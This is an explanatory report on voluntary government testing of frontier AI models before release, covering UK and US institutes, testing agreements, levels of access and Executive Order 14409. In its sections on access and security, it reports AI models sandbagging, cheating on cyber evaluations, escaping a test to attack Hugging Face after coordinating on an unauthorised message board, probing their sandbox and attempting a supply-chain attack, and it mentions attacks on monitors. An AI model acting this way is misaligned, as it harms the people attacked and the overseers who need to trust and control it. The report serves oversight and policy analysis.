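# Voluntary government testing of frontier AI models before release, and the risk that industry peer review is captured

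## What testing a model before release means

A pre-release test of an AI model is an evaluation by someone outside the development team before the developer offers the model to customers or the public. In Britain and the United States, government bodies test the most capable models under testing agreements, in which developers voluntarily give the government access. The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. The American centre has had three names in three years, and for most of 2025 and 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements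 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

### Models, evaluations and elicitation

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A model at the frontier one year falls behind it the next, so a government that wants to test frontier models needs a rule for identifying them and has to keep revising it. Testers can check a program that only reads X-rays against that one use, but a general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer, and when training ends nobody, including the developer, has a full list of what it can do.

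An evaluation consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for running the model on them and a rule for scoring the results. In a cyber evaluation, for instance, testers might place the model in a sealed-off computer network with a planted flaw and count how often it breaks in. Software can run and score many such tasks without a person watching. NIST published draft guidance on these automated evaluations, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which it acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Other evaluations need human participants, such as uplift studies, which compare what volunteers can do with and without the model's help. NIST's draft on that method is open for comment until February 2027.

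Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. It matters because a low score can mean either that the model cannot do the task or that the tester never got it to perform. Safeguards are the obvious obstacle, since developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Asking a model with safeguards for help with a nerve agent mostly tests the safeguards. That is useful, but users find ways round them, and a thief who stole the model could remove them. For this reason, NIST reported, developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

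A model's score depends partly on how much computing time the tester gives it. A model that solves a task on one attempt in ten has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of solving it at least once in twenty independent attempts. Real attempts are seldom independent, so the gain is usually smaller, but two testers using different amounts of computing time can still report very different results for the same model. A score is best read as a lower bound on the model's ability, unless the model cheated on the tasks, which can happen.

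Governments also test models after release. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download the model's parameters and run it on their own machines. CAISI assessed it afterwards. CAISI can warn people about what it finds in such a model, but nobody can recall it. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to withdraw, although people will already have used it by then. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic, a leading American developer, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

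The main argument for testing earlier is that it gives governments time to prepare. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, a government that learns this a month ahead can start repairing its own systems before attackers have the same tool. The Congressional Research Service makes roughly this argument about Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which asks companies for a voluntary review window, the days when the government has access to a model before anyone else outside the developer. Release is an imperfect dividing line, though, because developers use new models internally before any customer sees them and keep adding tools after release.

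### Five arrangements that share the word "testing"

The same cyber evaluation could be used in any of five arrangements, which differ in who runs it and what consequences a bad result can have.

A developer's own tests come first and usually go deepest, because the developer's staff have the full model, its training history and more time than any outsider. But they work for the company that loses money if the release is delayed.

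In a voluntary government test, public employees test the model at public expense, and the developer can refuse the test or ignore its findings. As techUK (2024), the trade body for British technology companies, summarises AISI's position, the institute is not a regulator, treats its results as early warnings, does not declare models "safe" or "unsafe", and leaves the decision to release with the developer. A government may have other powers over a model, as the Anthropic case suggests, but those powers do not come from the testing agreement.

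A licence is permission that the law requires before release, as with a new medicine. The Congressional Research Service reads Executive Order 14409 as stopping short of requiring one. An intermediate option, often overlooked, is a law that requires a developer to take a test but not to pass it. The Congressional Research Service cites a House bill, H.R. 6356, that would make evaluation before deployment mandatory for certain models. Such a mandate becomes a licence only if the law also specifies what happens after a bad result.

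An external audit uses a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside both government and the developer. The developer usually hires the evaluator, so even an expert and honest one may want the next contract.

In industry peer review, a company's competitors assess its model, either directly or through a body they control. The state may have no part in the testing, though it can encourage the companies to do it. In September 2026, President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

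| Arrangement | Who tests | Who chooses and pays the tester | Can the result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | The developer's staff | The developer | Yes, if the developer so decides |
| Voluntary government test | A government body such as AISI or CAISI | The government, once the developer has agreed to give access | No |
| Licence | A regulator, or testers it accepts | Depends on the law; public funds or fees from applicants | Yes |
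| External audit | A third-party evaluator | Usually the developer | Only if a contract or a law gives it that force |
| Industry peer review | Competitors, or a body they control | The companies | Only if the companies have bound themselves beforehand |

A real scheme can fit more than one row. Suppose company A gives an unreleased model to a government institute, and two of the five people testing it are engineers on loan from company B, A's closest rival, which still pays their salaries. Such an arrangement is plausible. In 2023 a group of governments said they would "explore arrangements for skills exchange and secondments" to build up their testing, without specifying who would lend staff to whom. CAISI also has a strong reason to borrow staff, because its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has, according to ABC News.

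The public funds the institute but B pays the two engineers, so who pays doesn't settle whether this is a government test. Who controls the test is a better guide. If the institute's own staff picked the engineers, set the tasks, can overrule the scoring and write up the findings, then B controls nothing, and this is still a voluntary government test, though one with a conflict of interest. But if nobody else at the institute understands the cyber results well enough to question them, B is in effect reviewing A's model, and having the government's name on the report changes very little.

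A body meant to serve the public is captured when the influence of the firms it oversees leads it to consistently serve them. One skewed test does not show that, so neither version amounts to capture on its own. The loan also creates a problem unrelated to bias, because the engineers go back to B knowing what A is about to release.

### From Bletchley to CAISSI

Government testing of this kind dates from the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, signed a general declaration on AI safety, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*. A smaller group agreed to the undertakings on testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, without China, alongside companies including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind,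 Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed that developers have a responsibility to devise and run safety tests, that governments have an "increasing role" in ensuring that external evaluations happen, and that these should take place both before and after deployment. Governments also planned to invest in their own testing capacity and, where it was safe, to share results with other countries where a model would be in use. In a press release that day, the UK government (2023) presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging safety. The participants did accept that principle, but much of the text only records what they "acknowledged" and "recognised", and no company promised to hand over a particular model or to hold one back after a bad result.

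Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on the same day, turning an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, into a permanent body. The government said it wanted to avoid being surprised by AI. In the foreword to its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a House of Lords committee that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity", and dated its first announcement to 26 October. According to its own *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, the institute soon had two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations. The United States announced an institute of the same name that November, which grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. By August 2024 it had agreements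 with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. President Trump rescinded the Biden order on 20 January 2025, but the institute remained in place.

Both bodies then dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute*, and the American one became CAISI in June 2025, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Lutnick defended the American change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The Bletchley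 participants had also wanted tests for significant societal harms. Lutnick's list omits these, although his "such as" suggests the list may not be complete.

"Security" here means both protecting AI from external threats and protecting the country from what a model can help people do. The Congressional Research Service describes the shift as one from safety, for example building human values into AI, towards the first kind of security, such as protection from cyberattacks. CAISI's remit includes both kinds, and the second is close to what the old institutes did under the name of safety. Voluntary agreements with developers also survived the renaming, so the testing itself probably changed less than the rhetoric.

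The third American name is the current one. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* confirms it, but the page is undated and doesn't explain the change. The likely cause is an executive order of 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies must now write "super intelligence", or SI, which for the moment means whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). The old name was still in use in late June, when a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). NIST's general page on AI, now headed "Super intelligence", was last modified the day after the order, and the new name appears on 12 October in Reuters'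 *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The link between the order and the centre's new name is inferred from these dates and the wording, but the inference is fairly safe.

The centre's tasks hardly changed. All six on the CAISSI page match those in Lutnick's statement almost word for word, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces the name of the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. The May 2026 agreements and the assessment of GLM-5.2 still use the name CAISI.

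## What a testing agreement contains

A testing agreement is usually a memorandum of understanding, which records what two sides intend to do, often without legally binding them. NIST withheld the texts of its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Britain has published one such text in full, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The agreement is between Google and DSIT, the ministry that runs AISI, and only two of its sentences mention AISI.

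### Parties, models and timing

Organisations other than the two that sign may also get access. In 2024 the US institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on safety "in close collaboration" with its British counterpart, NIST announced. The two institutes had agreed that April to test models jointly and share access to them, according to AISI. Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that June, and the institute shared its results. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cited this as an example of the partnership. Under the American agreements of May 2026, evaluators from across the government may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies, according to NIST.

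The government agency that signs an agreement can also change afterwards. By November 2026, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the American centre were reporting informally to a White House office, although the centre was formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. A company that agreed in 2024 to show its models to a measurement agency may not have expected the agency's staff to report to the White House.

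The British memorandum covers much more than testing. Google will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, named after its main AI model, for British departments, and British scientists will get priority access to its research tools. DSIT and Google also agreed that taking part would neither help nor harm the company's bids for future government contracts. This clause is sensible because a government that hopes to use a company's products has a motive not to embarrass the company with a test report.

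The 2024 agreements apply to "major new models", a phrase that NIST did not publicly define. It clearly covers a developer's new flagship, but may not cover an old model with new tools or a model that the developer uses internally and never sells. The British text refers to Google DeepMind's "frontier models" and does not define that term either. If the developer alone decides what is "major", it can leave a model out without breaking the agreement.

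The 2024 agreements provide access "prior to and following" public release, but the number of days is not public. An agreement can start access a set number of days before release, or at an event such as the end of the main training run. With a set number of days, testers get a nearly finished model but lose time if the company brings its launch forward. Starting at an event gives them longer, though the model may still change. In November 2025, AISI reported on tests of an unfinished model, a pre-release snapshot (a copy saved at one point in development) of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

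Executive Order 14409 sets a window of up to 30 days, discussed in the next section. The British memorandum promises AISI "priority technical access", and AISI describes its staff as having "priority access to top models", but neither phrase includes a date. By February 2024, according to its own index of its work, AISI had begun testing models before their release without needing the memorandum, six months before the first American agreements.

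### Five levels of access

At the shallowest level of access, testers send the model ordinary queries and read its answers, as any customer could. This tests the safeguards on the version attackers will use, but it measures ability poorly. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about dangerous chemistry, answers 30 correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses the other 60. If it had answered all 100, its score could have been anywhere from 30 to 90.

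A developer's automatic checks may suspend an evaluator's account for asking about nerve agents all day, and usage limits may cut a long test short. AISI and the security company Irregular found that evaluators need large budgets of tokens (the fragments of text by which developers measure use) to understand what recent models can do in cyber tasks. An agreement that grants access but doesn't cover usage limits could therefore lead to low scores without anyone intending it.

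The second level is a version without refusals, which requires removing two kinds of safeguard. Filters outside the model block certain questions and answers, and the developer can switch them off. The model's own tendency to refuse comes from training, so removing it requires a different version, perhaps one saved before that training or one retrained to comply. With both safeguards gone, the model attempts the 60 questions it had refused, and the testers can score all 100. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI models with "reduced or removed safeguards", which could describe either step or both.

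Testers given a model without refusals still need the ordinary version, so that they can measure how hard its safeguards are to get around. The two versions may also differ in other ways, particularly if the developer kept training the ordinary one after saving the copy for testing.

The third level is the model's written reasoning. Many current models reason at length in writing before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. The full text helps testers tell whether a model got a question wrong because it lacked the knowledge, ran out of computing time, or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. It can also reveal when a model succeeded by cheating, for example by finding the answer in a stray file, which does not show that it can break into a network. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

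An investigation from the same summer shows how much such records can contain. In July 2026 AI models escaped from an internal test at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. From about 1,300 transcripts, the groups worked out that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that some 700 had joined the attack, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by an American non-profit group over government secrecy about AI. That would have been very hard to establish from the agents' final outputs. But a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer and can leave out the consideration that mattered most, so a transcript that shows misconduct is stronger evidence than one that shows none.

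At the fourth level, testers can train the model further, usually on examples of the behaviour they want. This shows what a determined user could turn the model into. It also helps detect sandbagging, because a model that has been hiding an ability will often display it after training on a modest number of correct answers, whereas a model that lacks the ability needs far more. Further training can also expose weaknesses in safeguards that otherwise look sound. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of the training data. It found that the filtering worked but might not withstand further training. Developers can allow such training on their own servers, so testers need not hold a copy of the model.

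The fifth level is access to the weights, the model's parameters. With them, testers can run the model on their own machines for as long as they like, retrain it and read its reasoning in full. They can also study the intermediate numbers the model computes as it produces an answer, searching for patterns that accompany, say, a false statement, or changing the numbers to see how the answer changes. These methods are still unreliable, but they are the only ones on this list that don't depend on what the model writes. A developer can allow some of this without handing over the weights by letting testers run their own code on its servers.

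Little is known about how much access the real agreements give. NIST has publicly confirmed access at the second level and has not mentioned the deeper levels. The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, which might mean either that the government holds the weights on its own secure machines or that the developer runs the model for it on a secure network. In Britain, Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's expanded research partnership with AISI will look for ways to discover how large language models arrive at their outputs. That is hard to do through ordinary queries, although Google's own staff could handle the parts that need the weights.

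### Disclosure, confidentiality and publication

Testers also need information they cannot get by running the model. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of skill, and only the developer can check whether they were. Testers who know how the safeguards work can target their weak points, as a well-informed attacker would. AISI has done some work of this kind, and in July 2026 it described early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier AI companies use to check their own models for bad behaviour.

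The British memorandum provides for sharing technical information about what frontier models can do and how they affect the world, including signs that progress is accelerating. It does not mention training data or the design of safeguards. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service expects developers who take part in the scheme under Executive Order 14409 to face "more probing questions" about their models' architecture, training data and results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

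Confidentiality terms have to protect both sides. The developer wants to keep its methods and launch plans from competitors. The government needs to protect its tests, because a good test of whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon may contain sensitive knowledge. If testers send their questions through the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read them and could train the next model on them. Running the tests in a classified environment can prevent that.

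The secrecy over the agreements themselves is harder to justify. A clause on technical access might help a competitor, but a notice period or a rule on publication probably would not. Protect Democracy makes a similar distinction in its lawsuit over the framework that the White House drew up under the executive order. It asks for the text, the terms, the names of participants and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmarks. According to Protect Democracy, the government has already shared the framework with selected AI companies, and an unnamed official acknowledged that it was unclassified but saw no reason to "broadcast" unclassified documents "to everyone". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September 2026. In Britain, DSIT did publish its memorandum with Google,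 but this helps Protect Democracy's case only a little, because the memorandum contains so little about testing that it was easy to publish.

An agreement can let testers publish their results freely, let the developer check a draft for secrets first, or require the developer's consent. Requiring consent gives the developer far more control than a check for secrets, because it can then suppress a bad result and publicise a good one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. The British and American institutes still published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 that December, but outsiders don't know whether they needed permission.

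AISI publishes some findings that are unfavourable to developers. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. This suggests that developers cannot veto everything, although readers cannot know what AISI has left out.

### Bad results and exit

In the public record, a bad test result usually leads to a discussion between the government institute and the developer. The US institute planned in 2024 to suggest "potential safety improvements" to Anthropic and OpenAI, and NIST described the 2026 agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements". An agreement could go further without becoming a licence, for example by requiring the developer to answer each finding in writing or to give notice before releasing a model with a serious unfixed problem. Neither NIST's announcements nor the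 British memorandum includes such a requirement.

Governments can still use other means to act on what they learn. The order that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 rested on export-control law, according to Protect Democracy. Developers will probably consider this when deciding how much to show a government.

The British memorandum runs for 36 months and is "voluntary, not legally binding". It has no clause on leaving early, but hardly needs one, since either side can stop at any time. A more serious omission is whether a government that has held a model's weights, or a set of its transcripts, must delete them after the agreement ends, and whether it may still publish what it found. Other documents may cover some of this, because DSIT and Google signed "without prejudice to any existing or future binding agreements". Google DeepMind and AISI also have a separate memorandum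 on safety and security research, which Isaac and Larter of Google DeepMind announced.

| Clause | US agreements of August 2024 | UK memorandum with Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Public | Public |
| Models covered | "Major new models"; definition not public | "Frontier models", with no definition |
| Start of access | Before and after release; number of days not public | "Priority" access, with no dates |
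| Depth of access | Not public | "Technical access", with no levels |
| Disclosure by the developer | Not public | Capabilities and real-world impacts; nothing on training data or safeguard design |
| Confidentiality | Not public | Data privacy only |
| Publication of results | Not public | No clause |
| After a bad result | Feedback planned; any duty to respond not public | No clause |
| Duration and exit | Not public | 36 months; no clause on leaving early |

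### Who has signed since 2024

Anthropic and OpenAI were the only developers with announced testing agreements with the US government until May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them. By then, the government had revised its agreements with the first two companies. A spokesperson told Axios that these partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). NIST said the parties had renegotiated the agreements to match the commerce secretary's directions to CAISI and the administration's AI Action Plan, but it did not identify which clauses changed.

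NIST's 2024 announcement described research into "safety risks" and ways to reduce them. Its 2026 announcement discussed national security and added the aim of understanding "the state of international AI competition". Classified testing and the participation of other agencies are also new in the public description, though the original agreements may have allowed both. NIST also said the drafters had left room to respond quickly to advances in AI. That flexibility is sensible in a fast-moving field, but it means the terms could change again without the public knowing.

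The 2026 announcement no longer included the British institute, although the two bodies still work together. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

In June 2026 the Trump administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary review, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), which relied on a New York Times report. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Meta as the only holdout among major American developers. The headline of Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, suggested that a deal was close. In late September Meta signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety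 commitments*. That commitment is a different kind of document, and signing it does not show that Meta has agreed to government testing.

AISI's arrangements have grown more gradually. By September 2025 it had voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. The Google DeepMind memorandum followed that December. An agreement with Microsoft came in May 2026, on the same day as the American agreement. According to AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, the two will develop methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and study how conversational AI interacts with people in sensitive situations. The last topic is well outside CAISI's focus on national security.

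### Better evidence against a greater risk of leaks

Each further level of access improves the evidence and gives the developer more to lose. A leak of the questions and answers from an ordinary test does the developer little damage. A leak of the model's written reasoning does more, because a competitor can train its own model to imitate it. Theft of the weights is the worst case. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Whoever has the copy can remove the safeguards, so the theft would harm the public as well as the developer.

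Developers have publicly welcomed government testing while saying little about how deep it should go. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2024 that it was important for testing to happen "at a national level", Nextgov/FCW reported. Microsoft tests its own models, but it argues in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that national security testing depends on expertise "uniquely held by institutions like CAISI" and AISI. That is a good reason to let a government test models, and companies also get free expert advice on their products. Microsoft will also develop evaluation methods and datasets with NIST. The company knows a great deal about testing AI, so the collaboration may well produce better tests, but it also gives Microsoft influence over the methods that the government may use to judge its models.

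Testers argue for going deeper because a shallow test can miss a danger altogether. NIST presents models with weakened safeguards as necessary for a thorough evaluation, and AISI's findings on cheating and on further training suggest that the deeper levels are often worth having too. The Congressional Research Service, however, warns that gathering sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems creates an attractive target. An attacker might then need to break into only one agency instead of five companies.

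AISI's own experience shows that the model under test can also be a danger, even if nobody steals its weights. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent confined to a test environment on its research platform had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite measures to prevent this. In a worse incident later that year, agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI traced part of it to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on).

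The institute disclosed the incident, and on 1 October it described changes to its security and the work that remained. A developer could fairly conclude that AISI is honest about its mistakes, and still wait to see those changes working before sharing anything more sensitive. For most purposes, it seems better to test on the developer's own servers, with access to the model's full reasoning and permission to train it further. This gives testers most of what they need without creating a second copy of the weights. However, the developer can watch the test, which is a serious drawback when the questions are secret or the testers suspect the developer of hiding something.

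## The United States framework of June 2026

Each testing agreement covers one developer, but Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary scheme for the whole industry. Security agencies lead the scheme, which is aimed at models that are good at hacking. Much of the order is about defending the government's own networks. Section 3 covers testing before release, but it left the details to a framework that officials finished two months later and have refused to publish.

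### What section 3 provides

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security 60 days to carry out section 3. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The departments only have to consult NIST, which they do through the Commerce Secretary.

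Their first task was to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". If the benchmark had 100 hacking tasks and the threshold were 60, a model that solved 50 with one attempt at each might solve more than 60 with ten, so the threshold means little without a rule about elicitation. Any such rule is presumably part of the classified process. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so under the order's wording, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

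The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's cybersecurity adviser), the president's science adviser, the head of Homeland Security's cyber agency and others in the Department of War. None of them has a veto. "Such a determination" could refer to the threshold or to the status of a particular model. In *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the law firm Cooley takes it to mean the status of particular models. If the director decides both, the NSA sets the standard and applies it. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which gives nobody a right to see them.

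The departments also had to design the voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against misuse by insiders. It can also work with the government to choose trusted partners, organisations that receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, might use the model to find flaws in its control software before criminals can use it to do the same. The order doesn't specify how many partners there should be, how early they receive the model, or how to settle disagreements over who they should be.

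The last clause of section 3 bars reading the section as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not limit the government's powers outside section 3, including the export-control law that it used against Anthropic ten days later. Under a later clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that thought officials had turned the review into a licence in practice would need to sue under some other law.

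The agencies must carry out the benchmarking, and the NSA can test any model that is already on sale, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Breaking Defense (2026), a military news site, was therefore only partly right to warn that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's part in the scheme.

### Counting the 30 days

The 30 days count back from the date on which a developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and not from its release to the public. (The word "other" suggests that the government counts as a trusted partner too.)

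Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 29 March. The government's access could start on 30 January, 30 days before these partners get the model and 58 days before the public does. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, access would start on 27 February, only two days before the partners get the model.

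Many reports misstate when government access begins. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) put it 30 days before public release. Breaking Defense said that agencies and partners would both get the model 30 days before publication. Cooley gave the correct starting point. The error obscures the stage between release to partners and release to the public, when banks and utilities can repair their systems. The order sets no minimum length for that stage, so a developer could release a model to the public one day after giving it to partners.

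Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer would still be within the order's terms if it offered three days or cut a review short by launching earlier than planned.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which in this example would have started access on 1 December 2026. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Access would then have started on 15 February. A shorter window burdens developers less and gives testers less time with each model, but it also reduces the number of models under review at once. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. If all six had been covered and had used the full window, the government would have been reviewing about six models at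 any time with a 90-day window, and about two with a 30-day window.

### From the abandoned draft to the August framework

Trump was due to sign the 90-day version on 21 May 2026. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning to pass on the industry's worries that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement and slow American companies down. Trump told reporters he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, and Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) gave the same reason for the delay.

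The objectors gained fairly little. Gizmodo published the draft in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, and the draft's clause against licensing is identical to the one Trump signed twelve days later. BGR found two notable changes in the signed order: the window was 60 days shorter, and NIST's advice now went through the Commerce Secretary. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the argument, since Trump signed "practically the same document".

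While officials worked on the framework, they also told CAISI to pause publishing its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 still came out in July, so the pause was either brief or had exceptions.

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework had been complete by its deadline, but would not describe its contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the final version with a larger group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia. The companies at that meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private.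 Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The White House had no plans to publish the framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that the order did not require it to.

Nearly everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended these briefings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that, according to these people, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. "Closed-source" means that the developer does not release the weights. The order bases coverage on a measured level of cyber capability. Compared with the order's definition, the reported one covers national security risks beyond hacking but leaves out open models. How the two definitions fit together is not public.

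The same people said the government would keep models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them, and that officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. Testing such a version gives the best indication of what customers will get, but leaves the developer very little time to fix any serious problem the testers find.

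During the 30 days, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean the developer's own employees. If she is right, this may be the most demanding part of the framework, because it would restrict the developer's internal use of unreleased models, which most proposals for pre-release testing don't cover. A developer that relies on its newest model to write code would have to go without it, at least partly, for up to a month.

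The exclusion of open models is harder to defend. An early warning is most valuable for these models because nobody can recall open weights. The American government could hardly have expected Chinese developers to hand over their models in advance, but American companies publish open weights too. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Nolan found open-weight developers unsure whether they would gain or lose from being left out. They face fewer obstacles, but customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

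### The gaps in the order

Analysts at the Congressional Research Service examined the order on 9 July, before the framework was finished. They noted that it did not define a covered frontier model, provided no new money, and did not make clear which organisations would do the technical benchmarking or with what resources. They also warned that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

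The August framework settled only some of this. Participation looks better than the analysts feared, at least among the companies that attended. The definition is still vague. In Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026), one person said it amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Sources also said it was unclear how a company should approach the government and who would review its model. The criteria did prove narrow in one respect, since they exclude open models.

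Funding is still a problem for a related part of the order. Section 2 created a clearinghouse, since named GOLD EAGLE, through which agencies and companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. In August journalists were still asking who would pay for the clearinghouse's central technology, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), filed in its lawsuit over the framework.

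Another gap became obvious after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios found that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but not to the public. Section 3 also has no provision for a bad test result. If the NSA concluded on day 29 that a model could disable a power grid, nothing in the section would require the developer to delay the release.

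### The lawsuit

On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone the right to request federal records, subject to exemptions. It sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The group also asked for the legal basis for the scheme and made similar requests about GOLD EAGLE. The cyber director's office replied that it needed more than the usual 20 days. On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued and asked the court to order the records released by the end of the month.

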